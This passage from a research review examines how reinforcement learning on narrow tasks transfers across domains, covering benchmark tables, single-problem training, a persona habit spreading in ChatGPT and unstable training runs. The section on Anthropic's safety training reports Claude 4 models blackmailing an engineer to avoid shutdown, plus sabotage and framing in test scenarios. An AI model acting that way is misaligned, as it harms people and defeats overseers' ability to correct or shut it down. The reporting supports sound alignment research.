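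The base model may also matter. Within the Qwen family, BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score and lowered the larger one's, so a change from Qwen to Llama could also affect whether training in one environment helps or hurts in another.

Dependence on action lists, the explanation proposed for BabyAI, is a less likely cause of the losses Liu and colleagues found. Their prompts listed the admissible actions in all four environments, so an agent that had come to depend on a list would still have had one in every test.

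The studies also used different settings. Liu and colleagues allowed 512 or 1,024 tokens per response, penalised invalid actions, and showed the agent only its most recent observations. Xi and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens and kept the whole conversation. The scores measure different things too, since partial credit in WebShop can rise when the number of fully successful purchases does not.

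The starting checkpoint and the base model seem the most likely explanations, but the two studies differ in both. Training the released Llama model in the Qwen study's set-up would separate their effects. ALFWorld would be the most useful test because Llama could already do some of its tasks.

### Mathematics, programming and general knowledge

Single-question tests avoid some of these complications because the model doesn't have to learn a new set of commands. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long reasoning. They used GRPO with the same settings for all three, but gave each copy 40,000 problems from a different area: mathematics, programming, or questions that depend on general knowledge. They ran this experiment because the 18 published models they had also compared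 mostly differed in several ways at once.

They tested each copy on 16 benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
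| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the average in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 1.8. Programming scores rose, so the loss came from the knowledge benchmarks. Training on programming transferred less well to mathematics. Training on knowledge questions improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, even though the model's reward rose by 71% during training.

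Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. They argue that mathematics and programming follow definite steps, while questions about law or finance call for looser judgement that includes this stricter reasoning as one part. To support this, they had a language model label the steps in solutions from each area and compared how often each type of step occurred. Mathematics and programming were the most similar, with a divergence of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge and 0.69 for programming and knowledge.

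These numbers fit the transfer from mathematics to programming. They can't explain why knowledge training helped mathematics but mathematics training didn't help knowledge, because the measure gives the same value in both directions. Scores on FinBench, a finance test, fell by 5 to 11 points after all three kinds of training, including training on knowledge questions. Something common to the three runs, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers, could have caused the drop regardless of the training subject.

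#### Does the gap grow, and does the model matter?

The researchers repeated the mathematics training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model. Each time, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change in other subjects by about 5 points, which they take as a sign that limited transfer is inherent in the training. But the gap was about the same size whether the model got worse or better at other subjects. The original model lost 1.8 points outside mathematics, while the Llama model gained 1.4, a statistically significant improvement.

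Hu and colleagues also followed one mathematics run for 1,200 steps. Between step 100 and the end, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, and the loss in other subjects grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gap between mathematics and other subjects therefore widened mostly because mathematics improved.

A model trained on a mixture of the three subjects improved by 1.9 points in programming but lost 2.2 in knowledge and 3.6 in mathematics. The mathematics result is hard to interpret. The mixed model's score on MATH-500 fell from 84.2% before training to 66.0%, but several models trained only on mathematics also fell to about 73% on that benchmark while improving on the others. The main mathematics model, by contrast, scored 87.1%. Such a large difference between similar runs suggests a change in how answers were produced or graded rather than a loss of mathematical skill.

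#### Transfer in very small models

The improvement from training and testing on the same subject also depends on the starting model. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, report that GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2 points on MATH-500 and by 5.2 on PharmDB, a set of questions about drugs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 on PharmDB. A weak result in a new subject may therefore be due to the combination of model and subject as much as to a failure of transfer.

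To control what the models had seen, they trained transformers with 45 million parameters from scratch to manipulate short strings. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed rule, so that TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. Another moves the first character to the end. As in the experiments with zoo and school problems, reinforcement learning generally failed on a kind of problem missing from pretraining.

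When pretraining had included the kind of problem being tested, transfer depended on how similar it was to the kind practiced. Practice with two replacements in a row improved performance on three in a row, but practice with one did not. Practice on each of two operations separately helped only slightly with combinations of them. Transfer was least successful when the alphabet changed. Practice with upper-case letters worsened results on lower-case letters, even though the same rule applied to both. A larger model, with half a billion parameters, also forgot much of what it knew about the alphabet it had not practiced.

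Ni and colleagues argue that GRPO can only reweight answers the starting model already gives. They rely on the formula for the best policy from the section on theory, which gives zero probability to any answer that started with zero. But the formula allows larger changes to the other answers than their conclusion suggests. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a model that is right once in a million attempts would end up right more than 99.99% of the time. The obstacle in practice is that training is unlikely ever to sample such a rare correct answer, as in the zoo and school experiments.

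### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and filled every training batch with copies of one mathematics problem. If models could use what they learn from reinforcement learning only in the training context, a single problem should be about the worst possible training set.

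Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% and 35.9%, so the other 1,208 added almost nothing. Nearly every problem used this way raised MATH-500 accuracy by about 30 points or more, except those so hard that the model rarely earned a reward. Training on a problem from one branch of mathematics improved scores in all the others.

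The benefit also extended to questions outside mathematics. The table shows percentage accuracy on ARC-Easy (the science test used in the Alice and Bob study) and the harder ARC-Challenge.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| One problem | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| 1,209 problems | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| 7,500 problems | 51.6 | 32.8 |

The follow-up *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can improve performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects worked even better.

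The model was solving the practice problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. GRPO gets no task signal from a group of answers that are all correct, so the continued learning must have come from occasional mistakes and from the other terms in the objective, including a bonus for randomness that Wang and colleagues found important.

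After about 1,400 training steps on one of the problems, the model's answers to that problem became long, unreadable mixtures of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its answers to test questions, however, stayed readable and accurate.

#### How much was already there?

One problem can't teach a model enough mathematics to double its score, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The problem was easy for the model, which gave the correct answer, a wind speed of about 12.7, in 58% of attempts before training. Training worked even though the answer key used a slightly wrong value, 12.8.

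Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain from training on some problems, and from training on the full set, came from correcting the format of the model's answers. When they trained the model with only the bonus for randomness and no reward for correct answers, its MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the best problem. The starting score of 36.0% therefore greatly understates what the model could do before training.

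The same caution applies to the science questions. A score of 48% on ARC-Easy is low, given that the original Gemma 3 1B scored 65%. A mathematics model that has trouble presenting a multiple-choice answer could gain several points from better formatting.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. On a single attempt, the trained model solved 19.3% of them and the base model solved 10.0%. The researchers then let the base model write the answers but changed some of its tokens to see how much of the gap this would close.

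| How the base model wrote its answers | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 10.0% |
| Made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, using its own most likely token where the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token where the models disagreed | 18.4% |

The trained model almost always began its answers with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word recovered about a third of the gain from training. Using the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens recovered about 90%, although this affected only 4% of the text. The base model wrote the rest, so it evidently already had most of the mathematics it needed.

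The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per answer, which is more than "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Each choice affects everything that follows it. The base model's own choices at those points were much less useful. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability, and it brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The training had therefore taught the model something about which choices to make, beyond making its already likely choices more likely.

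Habits such as starting carefully, checking a step and putting the answer in the expected place could spread from one problem to many. They are useful in both geometry and algebra, and a model can practise all three on a question about wind. Training in BabyAI offers less practice in these habits, because reward there depends mostly on choosing the right move in a grid. The comparison is only suggestive, because the single-problem experiments used tests that a model answers in one reply, and nobody in these studies trained a model on one mathematics problem and then tested it on a shopping task.

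## What has been seen in models trained for use

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained models in order to study training. Developers who build models for people to use usually combine many kinds of data and several stages of training, so their reports rarely isolate a single cause. But the reports show which of these effects occur in practice.

### Eighteen released models

The survey that led Hu and colleagues to run their controlled experiment started with 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers narrowed these to 18 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data. They compared each one with the model it was fine-tuned from, using the 16 benchmarks from the controlled experiment.

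On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. The table splits these averages by training subject.

| Trained on | Models | Change in trained subjects | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Programming | 5 | +10.3 | +0.4 |
| Both | 4 | +4.3 | −10.7 |
| Finance | 2 | −3.7 | −16.7 |
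| Chat or following instructions | 2 | −9.5 | +4.2 |

The tests in the last column differ from row to row. For models trained only on mathematics, they include programming, which tends to improve along with mathematics. For the four models trained on both, they include only the knowledge questions, and all four models got worse at those.

The overall loss also depends on a few models. Three of the 18 lost more than 23 points outside their training subjects. Without them, the average change is a gain of 1.3 points, or a loss of 0.3 if the model with the largest gain is also left out. Eight models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, so their results elsewhere are poor evidence about whether improvements transfer.

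Hu and colleagues highlight the 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner, a programming model, which gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere. Because its developers used almost no outside data, Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to reinforcement learning itself rather than to overfitting on a large dataset. But the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25.0 points in programming and 24.3 elsewhere, while the 3-billion-parameter version lost 6.3 in programming and gained 2.6 elsewhere. All three versions were trained with reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain why their results differ so much.

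Some of the changes probably come from the format of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting version of three of the models, scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with three possible answers each. Guessing would score about 33%, and the much smaller starting model in the controlled experiment scored 61.6%. The Llama model most likely scored so low because the grader could not parse most of its answers. If so, a change of format alone could move a score by tens of points.

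Twelve of the 18 models in the survey scored lower outside their training subjects, two of them by less than half a point. This is decent evidence that released models often lose some accuracy there, but it reveals little about the cause. The developers used different starting models, data, algorithms and settings, and any developer may have added supervised training between the two versions, so even with perfect grading the survey could not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

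### A habit rewarded under one persona

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much smaller change in a much larger system. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

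One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, called Nerdy, used a system prompt describing a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

To find the cause, the researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the rate of mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it.

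So the habit was concentrated in one persona and also spread beyond it. OpenAI gives only the proportions, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the share of replies that mention goblins rises from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Both rates quadruple. On the log-odds measure from the section on theory, the change without the prompt is about 98% of the change with it, which suggests that nearly all of the selection was shared. Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, still grows from about 1 point to about 4, which on its own would make the habit look tied to its prompt.

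The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures could have spread beyond the Nerdy personality in two ways. Reinforcement learning may have changed parameters that every prompt uses. OpenAI also reuses model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can teach the habit without a Nerdy prompt, and its researchers found many goblins, gremlins and other creatures in GPT-5.5's examples. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the researchers found the cause.

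The rise during training fits the first route, and the contaminated examples fit the second. OpenAI does not report a run that removed only the reward or only the examples, so it is unknown how much each contributed. It also does not measure how far the Nerdy persona was from the default, the distance that Zhao and colleagues use to explain spread.

### Safety training in chat, and agents with tools

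Anthropic had the opposite problem, because its models' good behaviour did not generalise far enough. Its researchers tested models in fictional scenarios where a model acting as an agent could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong. The Claude 4 models sometimes did so, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have caused it, or safety training might not have covered situations of this kind. They favour the third. Nearly all the reinforcement learning environments meant to make Claude 4 harmless were conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. If they are right, the behaviour is a failure to transfer rather than the loss of an earlier ability.

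Part of their evidence is that behaviour in these scenarios improved during reinforcement learning in later experiments. But those runs used only environments that targeted harmlessness, so the improvement is evidence against the first explanation and much weaker evidence against the second, which concerns training for other abilities.

A more direct test changed the training environments, which originally contained harmful requests in ordinary chat with a short system prompt or none. The researchers created versions that kept the user's message but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster in the agentic scenarios, even though it never had to act as an agent in training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant"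 in their results. They changed the tools and system prompts together, so either could be responsible.

#### Chat examples that did carry over

Other experiments in the same work show that the effects of training in chat can extend to other settings. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example responses and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

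| Examples used in training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of these | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

The advice examples were ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion. Training on 3 million tokens of them matched the best result from the imitation scenarios, which took about 85 million. The examples hardly helped unless Claude first revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. So the content of the answers mattered a great deal, and the chat format did not stop the training from working. These results come from supervised training, but Kutasov and colleagues report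 similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that imitated the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, which could explain the gap. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, however, the model trained on advice also did better on a broad assessment of alignment than the models trained on imitation scenarios, a difference that the blackmail test alone did not show.

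### Why the goblins spread further

A model can put "goblin" into almost any reply, so the habit could spread to new contexts unchanged. The chat training taught Claude how to respond to users' harmful requests, but in the blackmail scenario no user asks for anything harmful, and the model has to recognise for itself that one of its options is wrong. To behave well there, it must extend what it learned to a different kind of decision.

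The companies also measured different things. OpenAI treated a proportional rise in the use of a rare word as spread. Anthropic counted failures in scenarios designed to tempt the model, where a 22% failure rate looks like confinement even if chat training had already lowered it. The reused outputs may also have contributed to the spread of the goblins.

Good conduct can also generalise broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, took a standard mixture of reinforcement learning data at OpenAI and added a small share of conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one given the same starting point and amount of reinforcement learning, but without the added conversations. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations,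 including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful behaviour by agents.

The model improved on tests unrelated to health even when the added conversations were all about health, and it improved on health when the researchers left out health and science. Prompts that pushed the model towards a harmful persona lowered its scores less than they lowered the other model's.

Admitting uncertainty is useful in almost any exchange, so these results fit the explanation above. However, 44 out of 53 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the evaluations measure related behaviour and so are not independent. The health result also comes from adding health conversations to a broad training mixture, and training on them alone might have worked less well.

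### Specialists as a stage of production

Some developers now plan for gains in one skill to harm others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "see-saw" in which improving one skill makes others worse. Xiaomi therefore trains a separate specialist model for each subject and then combines them into one. The Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists for Solar Open 2, in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each as excelling in its own area but "neither balanced nor deployable alone".

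To combine specialists, the developers have the final model write its own answer to a prompt. They then train it to match the probabilities a specialist would give each possible next token in that answer, by reducing the KL divergence between the two models. The final model learns from the specialist in the prompt's subject, such as mathematics or programming. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the method avoids the losses in performance that often occur when developers apply reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks.

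The developers deliberately assembled the final model's conditional policy. Their choice of method suggests that they see interference between skills often enough to justify a dozen training runs. A table of every specialist's scores on all the skills, with a row for the starting model, would be better evidence of how narrow the specialists are.

### Training a model for a single answer

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time to get one excellent solution to it. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and chose problems with a graded score, such as the speed of a program. A run had 25,600 attempts, 512 in each of 50 training steps, and cost about $500.

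Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. Here only the best attempt counts, so the researchers changed the objective to

J = log [average of exp(β × R)]

which gives each attempt an advantage, before a KL penalty, of

A = exp(β × R) / [average of exp(β × R)] − 1

If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 3, subtracting the mean gives advantages of −1.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25. Ordinary training therefore reinforces the two attempts that scored 2 as well as the best one. With β = 2, the new formula gives about −0.99, −0.57, −0.57 and 2.14, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. A large β made training unstable early on, and a small β gave too little signal later, so the software adjusts β during training.

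The researchers also had the software store earlier solutions and prompt the model to improve one of them. The software favours solutions that scored well or led to others that did, but it sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried.

The method lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a 1955 question in number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program that would have won a past AtCoder programming contest, scoring 567,062 points to the human winner's 566,997. It did not always set a record. On a circle-packing problem, for example, it only matched the best known result. The model without this training also beat the earlier Erdős bound, reaching 0.380906 in the best of 25,600 attempts, so training was not always necessary to improve on a known result.

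The researchers separated the effects of training and reuse on a task from a competition in programming GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The goal was to speed up a matrix operation used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The table shows how long the fastest program from each run took, in microseconds.

| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Fastest program |
|---|---|---|
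| New objective | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| New objective | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Training helped a lot, but only when it used the new objective and could build on earlier solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the single problem was hardly better than no training.

#### Why poor transfer would not matter

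Most developers train a policy that people will use repeatedly, so its performance on new tasks matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the best artefact the policy produces and then no longer need the policy. They point out that its average reward could be very low, as long as it broke the record once. If training made the model worse at everything else, this would do no harm, because nobody would use it for anything else. But training on a single problem need not have this effect. In the experiments described earlier, training on one mathematics problem improved performance on many others.

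The artefacts may still need to work in other conditions, and the researchers tested this for the matrix task. The Sodarace paper has no such test. The reward measured speed only on Nvidia's H100, but the researchers also ran the best program on three other GPUs and compared it with the fastest human entry for each GPU. Times are in microseconds.

| GPU | Fastest human entry | Program rewarded on the H100 |
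|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371.1 | 1,161.2 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531.5 | 2,198.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,038.9 | 914.2 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 1,555.7 |

The program won on all four GPUs, though its lead was smaller on the H100 than on the A100 or the MI300X. It saves time mainly by merging small operations so that the GPU moves less data to and from memory, and it leaves the largest multiplications to the manufacturer's software. Both choices make sense on any of these GPUs. The demands of the four GPUs conflict much less than those of a tunnel and a field of bumps, so training with a reward measured on one GPU could produce a program that also suits the others.

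A second GPU task gave a less favourable result. The researchers wanted a fast program for the AMD MI300X but had to measure the reward on Nvidia's H200. On the AMD GPU, the resulting programs did not significantly beat the best human entry, and a different program was fastest on each of the three machines tested. The programs may have lost their advantage when moved to another GPU, or the human entry may have been harder to beat.

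## Unstable runs and distance from the starting model

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from training runs that worked, but many runs fail. The reward climbs for a few hundred steps and then collapses, and the model does badly in every context, including the one it was trained in. How researchers count these runs affects what they conclude about narrow training. A successful run can also leave a model far from the starting model, and researchers disagree about whether that distance predicts how much the model forgets.

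### How runs break down

Each update depends on a small sample of outputs, so it is noisy. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers. All 16 will be wrong 72% of the time, and the problem then provides no training signal about the task. If exactly one answer is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the update pushes up the probability of every token in it, including those that had nothing to do with its success. Over many batches these irrelevant changes mostly cancel out. But the model generates its own training data, so one bad update can make the next batch worse.

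Parts of a system that start out untrained are especially hard to train with sparse reward. These included the Sodarace terrain network and part of the value function. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba left out value functions because they had found no general way to make them reliable.

Updates can also change the model too much. To save time, developers often generate one large batch of answers, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. By the last small batch, the model has changed since it generated the answers.

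A subtler mismatch affects even the first update. Most developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Write μ for the probabilities in the sampling program and π for those in the training program. For each token,

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

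The factor π_old/μ_old measures the mismatch between the programs, and π_new/π_old measures the change in the model since it wrote the answer. Training software can correct for both by multiplying each token's update by their product, π_new/μ_old.

The exact correction for a complete answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. Zheng and colleagues show that token-by-token methods in effect replace this product with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1. This approximation is accurate only when the deviations are tiny. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.01% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If each has become 0.2% more likely, the product is 7.4 and the approximation gives 3.

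They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of the network's components, called experts, process each token. As a stress test, they ran the sampling program at lower numerical precision than the training program. When they removed the correction for this mismatch, training quickly collapsed and the outputs became much less random. When they made two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless they also used both clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the training program reuse the experts chosen earlier.

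*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to the number format. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older format that covers a narrower range of values, it is about 1.0010. Over whole answers, FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

To see whether this mattered, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% on them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then got worse. A token-by-token correction delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A correction for whole answers kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy reached only 95%. With FP16, a basic policy gradient reached 99%.

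Qi and colleagues call numerical precision the root cause of the instability. That seems too strong, since Zheng and colleagues kept training stable with even lower precision in the sampling program, as long as they corrected for the mismatch and made only one update per batch. Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch, so their BF16 runs also trained on outdated samples. Still, their FP16 runs made four updates too and did not collapse, so better precision was enough to prevent collapse in that setting.

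The mismatch grew before runs collapsed, so it might serve as an early warning. One BF16 run, on a small Llama-based model, became unstable after about 150 steps. Another, which trained only a small set of added parameters, collapsed after about 600 steps and would have looked successful if stopped at step 500.

### What leaving out failed runs does to a result

Suppose a developer trains a robot designer twelve times with different random seeds. Nine runs work, and their robots travel an average of 8 metres on the training terrain, which is what the method produces when training works. The other three runs break down, and their robots don't move. The average over all twelve runs is 6 metres, which is a better guide to what the next run will produce.

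Leaving out failed runs can reverse a comparison between methods. A rival method that scores 7 metres in all twelve of its runs looks worse than the developer's method if the developer leaves out that method's failed runs, but better if the developer counts them.

It also affects measures of narrowness and forgetting. Suppose the starting model scores 4 metres on every terrain, and the working runs score 3 metres on terrains they weren't trained on.

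| Runs counted | Trained terrain | Other terrains | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that worked | 8 | 3 | +4 | −1 |
| All twelve | 6 | 2.25 | +2 | −1.75 |

Counting the failed runs shrinks the gap between trained and other terrains from 5 metres to 3.75, so the models look less specialised. It also raises the average loss on other terrains from 1 metre to 1.75, so training looks more harmful. Neither change reflects how a working model behaves in a new context. It makes sense to study that by analysing the working runs separately, provided the developer also reports that a quarter of the runs failed.

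Even then, the working runs may be unrepresentative. For example, if training tends to break down when a model specialises too quickly, the working runs will be those with less specialised models.

In the Sodarace study, runs with the image-reading network diverged more often, and only that version could accept a terrain it hadn't trained on. Any test on new terrain would therefore have to use the image-network runs that didn't diverge. If one of those models failed, the cause might be narrow training, or it might be an image network that had barely learned to distinguish terrains. A researcher could check whether the model still writes different robots for the trained terrains. If it doesn't, its failure on a new one is weak evidence about generalisation.

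Three runs per setting are also too few to show that a method is reliable. A method that breaks down in 63% of runs still has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Instability can be mistaken for an effect of the starting model. Zheng and colleagues prepared three versions of one model by fine-tuning it on the outputs of three different systems. Under a stable training method, all three reached similar final scores. If some runs had collapsed, the differences in score might have looked like an effect of the fine-tuning data.

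Better reporting would fix most of this. Researchers should report how many runs they started, each run's seed, settings and score, and when the failures happened. They should also decide what counts as a diverged run before seeing the results. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer than most work. It gives results over five seeds with standard errors, the code is public, and the researchers planned to publish the logs of every experiment.

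A standard error alone is not enough when runs either work or fail. If nine of twelve runs score exactly 8 and the other three score 0, the average is 6 with a standard error of about 1.0, although no run scored near 6. A plot with one dot per run would show the two groups. Researchers should report final scores as well as peak scores, because a peak score doesn't show whether the run later collapsed.

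### When rewards barely vary

A run can also go wrong while its reward and randomness look normal. This is what happens in template collapse, where an agent's written reasoning stops depending on its input. Wang and colleagues explain it as a problem of signal and noise. The signal comes from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt, and they derive a limit on its size:

size of task gradient ≤ C × √(variance of reward for that prompt)

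where C depends on how strongly the parameters affect the outputs. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 10 and 10, the square root of the variance is 5. If all four earn 5, it is zero, which leaves only the KL penalty and the bonus for randomness. On this account, a model gradually comes to ignore its condition when most of its prompts are like that.

The gradient measurements in the background section broadly support this, but they are less clear for the prompts with the least variance. The paper's text describes the task gradient for these prompts as nearly vanishing, but the caption to the same measurements calls it substantial but almost useless.

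The caption's version is plausible. PPO calculates advantages using a value function, whose errors don't disappear when all the rewards are equal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 5.00 and 5.01 produce advantages as large as rewards of 0 and 10. The limit above assumes that training subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Noise in the task gradient might therefore do as much damage as the penalty and the bonus.

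The KL penalty does not necessarily make a model less responsive to its prompt, because it pulls the model towards the reference model, and an ordinary reference model does respond to its prompt. (The Sodarace reference model, which had no terrain input, is an exception.) When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and the bonus, the variety of the reasoning changed more than its dependence on the input. This is some evidence against the idea that these terms cause the collapse.

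#### Filtering the prompts

Their remedy is to skip prompts whose rewards barely vary. At each step, the software ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, it keeps the first three. As the model improves and solves more prompts on every attempt, the filter discards more of them without any change in its settings.

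The table gives peak success rates in per cent without and with the filter. FrozenLake is a game about crossing slippery ice, MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and Countdown is a number puzzle.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
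| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

Filtering raised the average in all eleven tested combinations of model, algorithm and type of input. In a separate test on Sokoban, it also made each step 26% to 41% faster, because the software calculated fewer gradients. But differences of a few points may be noise. For what appears to be the same Sokoban set-up with PPO, the paper reports an increase from 12.9% to 28.9% with filtering in one place and from 15.6% to 23.6% in another.

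Wang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with four runs, each trained on only one quarter of the prompts, ranked by variance. Success on Sokoban was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, then 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% as variance decreased. They describe this as a steady decline, though it looks more like a drop between the upper and lower halves. Their measure of dependence on the input did fall at every step, from 0.95 to 0.73.

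Another of their comparisons fits the explanation badly. They kept every prompt but trained the model only on the eight best and eight worst attempts at each one. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

Filtering also stops helping when variance reflects luck. In FrozenLake, it helped when up to half of the movement was random, but no longer helped at 80%. Filtering can do harm when all the prompts have similar variance, because it throws away useful data. In one such FrozenLake experiment, success fell by 5 points.

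The filter has a further limitation for a generator with several conditions. If every early robot gets stuck in the tunnel, the rewards there don't vary, so the filter skips the tunnel. This prevents useless updates, but the model can't learn anything about tunnels until some robot gets through.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

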